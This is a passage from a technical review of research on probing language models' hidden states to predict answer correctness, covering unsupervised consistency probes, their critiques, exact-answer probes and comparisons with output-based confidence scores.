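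Goloviznina and Kotelnikov take this as support for the idea that right and wrong behaviour occupy different regions of the hidden states. But the models didn't produce these answers. Annotators wrote some of them, and GPT-4 Turbo rewrote those to bring the total to five. In the published example, the true answers are all about keeping a love affair secret, and several of the false ones are about a woman's death. Paraphrases of one statement should have more similar hidden states than different statements do, even if those states don't encode which statement is true.

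## Probes for correctness in large language models, 2022 to 2026

DistilBERT answered by selecting a span of words in a passage. Large language models generate their answers one token at a time, often without a passage, and a probe for errors uses the hidden states of the generated answer. This removes an ambiguity in the 2020 study about whether the hidden states came from the model's answer or the correct one, because the text contains no correct span that a researcher could measure instead.

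Generative models can also judge their own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as a score, now called P(True). According to Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, the score was fairly well calibrated for large models, meaning that answers scored 0.7 were right about 70% of the time. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) instead trained a small neural network on the hidden states of statements labelled true or false, according to Li and colleagues.

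### A probe trained without labels

The 2020 predictor needed correctness labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without them. They instead relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so their probabilities should sum to one.

Burns and colleagues write out a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They run both texts through the model and take the last token's hidden state from each. They then subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". Without this step, a probe could meet the requirement that exactly one answer be true just by detecting the final word.

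The probe turns each adjusted state $\phi$ into a probability that the text is true, $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi + b)$. Write $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

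The consistency term is zero when the probabilities sum to one. Alone, it would accept a probe that always returns 0.5, so the confidence term pushes the smaller probability towards zero:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

For a new question, the probe averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and compares the result with 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high value means "Yes" or "No", because a probe that swaps true and false throughout can satisfy it equally well. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and kept the more accurate one. This uses the test labels, though only for that one choice, and prevents any probe from scoring below 50%. They also outlined a way to choose without labels.

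On ten datasets where guessing would get 50%, the probe's accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models. The models' own outputs got 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels got 83.7%, so the label-free method missed much of what the hidden states contained. Burns and colleagues also put examples with wrong answers before the questions. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence for this result comes largely from one model.

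In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can bring the loss to zero, not only truth. For example, let $h$ be 1 for questions that mention an animal and 0 for the rest. If $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, the two always sum to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They had Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, process film reviews, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many training runs the probe identified the random word perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and the probes learned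 her opinion. Her opinion passes the logical test as well as the truth does, because if she considers a review positive, the text ending in "positive" matches her opinion and the one ending in "negative" doesn't.

Farquhar and colleagues planted these features, and the probes did well without them. But a researcher with no labels couldn't tell whether such features were affecting a probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and that the method then relies on the unstated assumption that truth is the next most prominent.

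### Comparing several answers

In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a score that requires no trained probe. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer is represented by a vector of hidden-state values. The score uses the eigenvalues of these vectors' covariance matrix, which measure how far the vectors spread out in different directions. A wide spread suggests that the answers differ in meaning and that the model may be wrong.

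This score measures agreement between whole answers, whereas answer-token similarity compares the tokens within one answer. It uses hidden states to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The score requires several answers per question, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time will look reliable. Chen and colleagues try to reduce such overconfident errors by cutting off extreme values in the hidden states. *D-Score* (2026) returns to a single pass through the model and looks for signs of error in the path of the hidden states, again without training a classifier.

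### Reading the tokens that matter

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe's success depends heavily on which token it reads. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Earlier probes usually read the last token of the reply or of the prompt.

Orgad and colleagues report AUROC, which is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Unlike the accuracy figures in the 2020 study, AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff or on how many answers are right. It also stays the same if the same amount is added to every score.

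The experiments covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten datasets. The models gave free-form answers, and a linear probe was trained with labelled answers. The table gives results for two models on trivia, Winobias (which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about who a pronoun refers to) and mathematics. The output column gives the best result among several scores based on token probabilities or P(True).

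| Model and dataset | Best output score | Probe on last token | Probe on exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, Math | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, Math | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe on the exact answer performs best in every row, sometimes by a wide margin. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled answers to questions from the same dataset, while the output scores involved no training.

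The advantage mostly disappeared on new datasets. A probe trained on one dataset usually beat guessing on another, but it rarely beat the best untrained output score, even though Orgad and colleagues counted reversed rankings as successes, so that an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two datasets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent correctness in several task-specific ways rather than in one general way.

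They also had models answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This helped little on questions the model usually got right. In some cases, it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or gave both with no clear preference. The probe could therefore identify a correct answer from the hidden states even when the model seldom gave it.

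### Right and wrong answers to one question

An AUROC computed over many questions can be high merely because a detector separates hard questions from easy ones. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard one ten times and gets one right. A detector that gives 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either question.

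*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by scoring each question separately. It pairs each right answer to a question with each wrong one and measures the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. For the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, the paper lists two right answers and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five and a probe ranked all eight. Yet the probe gave the best answer, "Volvo Buses", only a 0.465 chance of being right, so a probe that ranks answers well may still not give usable probabilities.

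Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on obscure facts, such as who someone's spouse is, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models. On average, the probe ranked 40% more pairs correctly than the best output score did (a relative difference, such as between 50% and 70%). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

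The practical gain was smaller. Models got 21.2% of the questions right in normal use, 22.3% when Gekhman and colleagues picked the most probable of the 1,000 answers, and 23.7% when they picked the one the probe scored highest. Here too, the probe was trained on labels, unlike the output scores.

### How much is already in the output?

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The models had to reply "YES" or "NO", so a classifier could not use a reply's wording or length to guess whether it was right. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, replied "YES" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were false, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964.

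This looks like hidden knowledge, but most of it was visible in the output scores. Before replying, the model computes one score for "YES" and another for "NO". The difference between them, the margin, was positive every time, but it was larger for valid conclusions and had an AUROC of 0.887 with no training. Requiring a higher margin before accepting "YES" raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, because it shifted the margins down by about the right amount. In the larger models, the probe added very little:

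| Model | Accuracy of replies | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's lower accuracy came mostly from 113 replies that contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

Villuri and colleagues tested the probe only on logical structures absent from its training, so it couldn't succeed by memorising templates. It also scored 0.897 when the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones, which means vocabulary doesn't fully explain the result. But a probe still scored 0.817 when they removed the premises. Much of the signal therefore reflected how plausible the conclusion sounded rather than whether it followed from the premises.

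The finding that the margin is nearly enough had exceptions. When the 4B model had to reply with arbitrary letters instead of "YES" and "NO", its margin had an AUROC as low as 0.03 in one arrangement. This means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed, which changing the threshold cannot fix. On short routes through a grid, which the 0.6B model could only partly follow, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.704 and the margin 0.587. The probe was also right on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged.

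Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output, but this doesn't follow for the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured. A misplaced threshold changes which answers a model accepts but not how it ranks them, and Gekhman and colleagues' measure uses only the ranking. Their P(True) score is also similar to the margin, yet it fell well short of the probe in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The difference may come from the tasks, since Villuri and colleagues' task requires checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues' requires recalling obscure facts.

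### Adding hidden states to a full set of output signals

Comparing one probe with one output score can't show whether the two contain the same information. Li and colleagues trained two detectors. The first used everything available without hidden states: the answer, its format and text, the token probabilities, the agreement among repeated answers, and the prompt. The second also used a score from a probe on the hidden states. Both detectors learned from the same labels, which removes the training advantage that probes had in the earlier comparisons.

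They tested two models on cybersecurity. In the open-ended task, the model had to name the catalogue identifier of a hacking technique or software weakness, and an invented identifier counted as an error. The other task was multiple choice. The figures are AUROC:

| Task and model | Outputs | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
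| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The largest was inflated because Llama usually explained its choice and the output detector hadn't received the explanation. Giving the detector the explanation reduced the gain to 0.0387.

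Hidden states improved the AUROC only slightly on identifiers, where there was little room for improvement. One minus the AUROC is the share of pairs that a detector ranks wrongly. With Llama's explanations included, hidden states removed about 14% of these ranking errors on identifiers and 16 or 17% on multiple choice. The relative gains were therefore similar, although the estimates for identifiers are imprecise. The identifier task is also unusually easy for an output detector. The same identifiers could appear in training and testing, and for Qwen the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

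Comparing hidden states with a weak baseline can greatly exaggerate their value. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and agreement among answers from Qwen's output detector, its score on multiple choice fell to 0.568, and the apparent gain from hidden states rose to 0.257, about nine times the original figure. The 2020 study omitted output confidence from its baselines, so its results may exaggerate the value of hidden states in the same way.

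### Difficulty and haste

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to predict a model's errors before it gave an answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin applied a probe to the hidden states up to the 48th token of the model's reasoning on synthetic logic questions, excluding replies that already contained an answer by then. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of those tokens.

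Difficulty could explain this, so Kirin repeated the test on 1,164 new questions and gave the baseline simple facts about each one, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof. The baseline now reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The interval includes zero, so it remains unclear whether hidden states add anything across questions.

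Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. But in most pairs, the model would state the wrong answer sooner. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs and only 52% of the rest, which suggests that it detected how soon the model would answer more than faulty logic. The within-question result was also inconclusive on school mathematics problems (53%) and on a related model (57%).

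The visible text was nearly as informative. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs. Villuri and colleagues found something similar when they let models write out their conclusions. Ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, matched or beat the probes. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without examining hidden states.

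These results conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found that adding hidden states improved a detector that already had the full text. One possible reason is that their detector represented text by the frequencies of words and short strings of letters. On Kirin's first set of questions, a detector of that type scored 0.641, while a fine-tuned language model reading the same text scored 0.770, about level with the probe. Li and colleagues might therefore have found smaller gains with a stronger text-based detector. But Kirin's fine-tuned model was unreliable. Its score fell to 0.523 when he labelled the replies by the first answer stated instead of the last, while the probe's score showed no similar drop.

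### Truth or persistence

A probe trained on correctness labels can also pick up something other than correctness. Tran trained one on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to short factual questions, froze it, and then continued each conversation. The probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer, as a measure of truth should, but it also rose on 79 of the 80 questions that the model still got wrong when asked again.

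Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model keeps its answer. The pattern held on questions the probe hadn't seen in training. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support once Tran trimmed its answers, but results from four other models didn't confirm the pattern. On Qwen2.5-7B, at least, a probe that separates right from wrong first answers can score an error higher simply because the model has repeated it.
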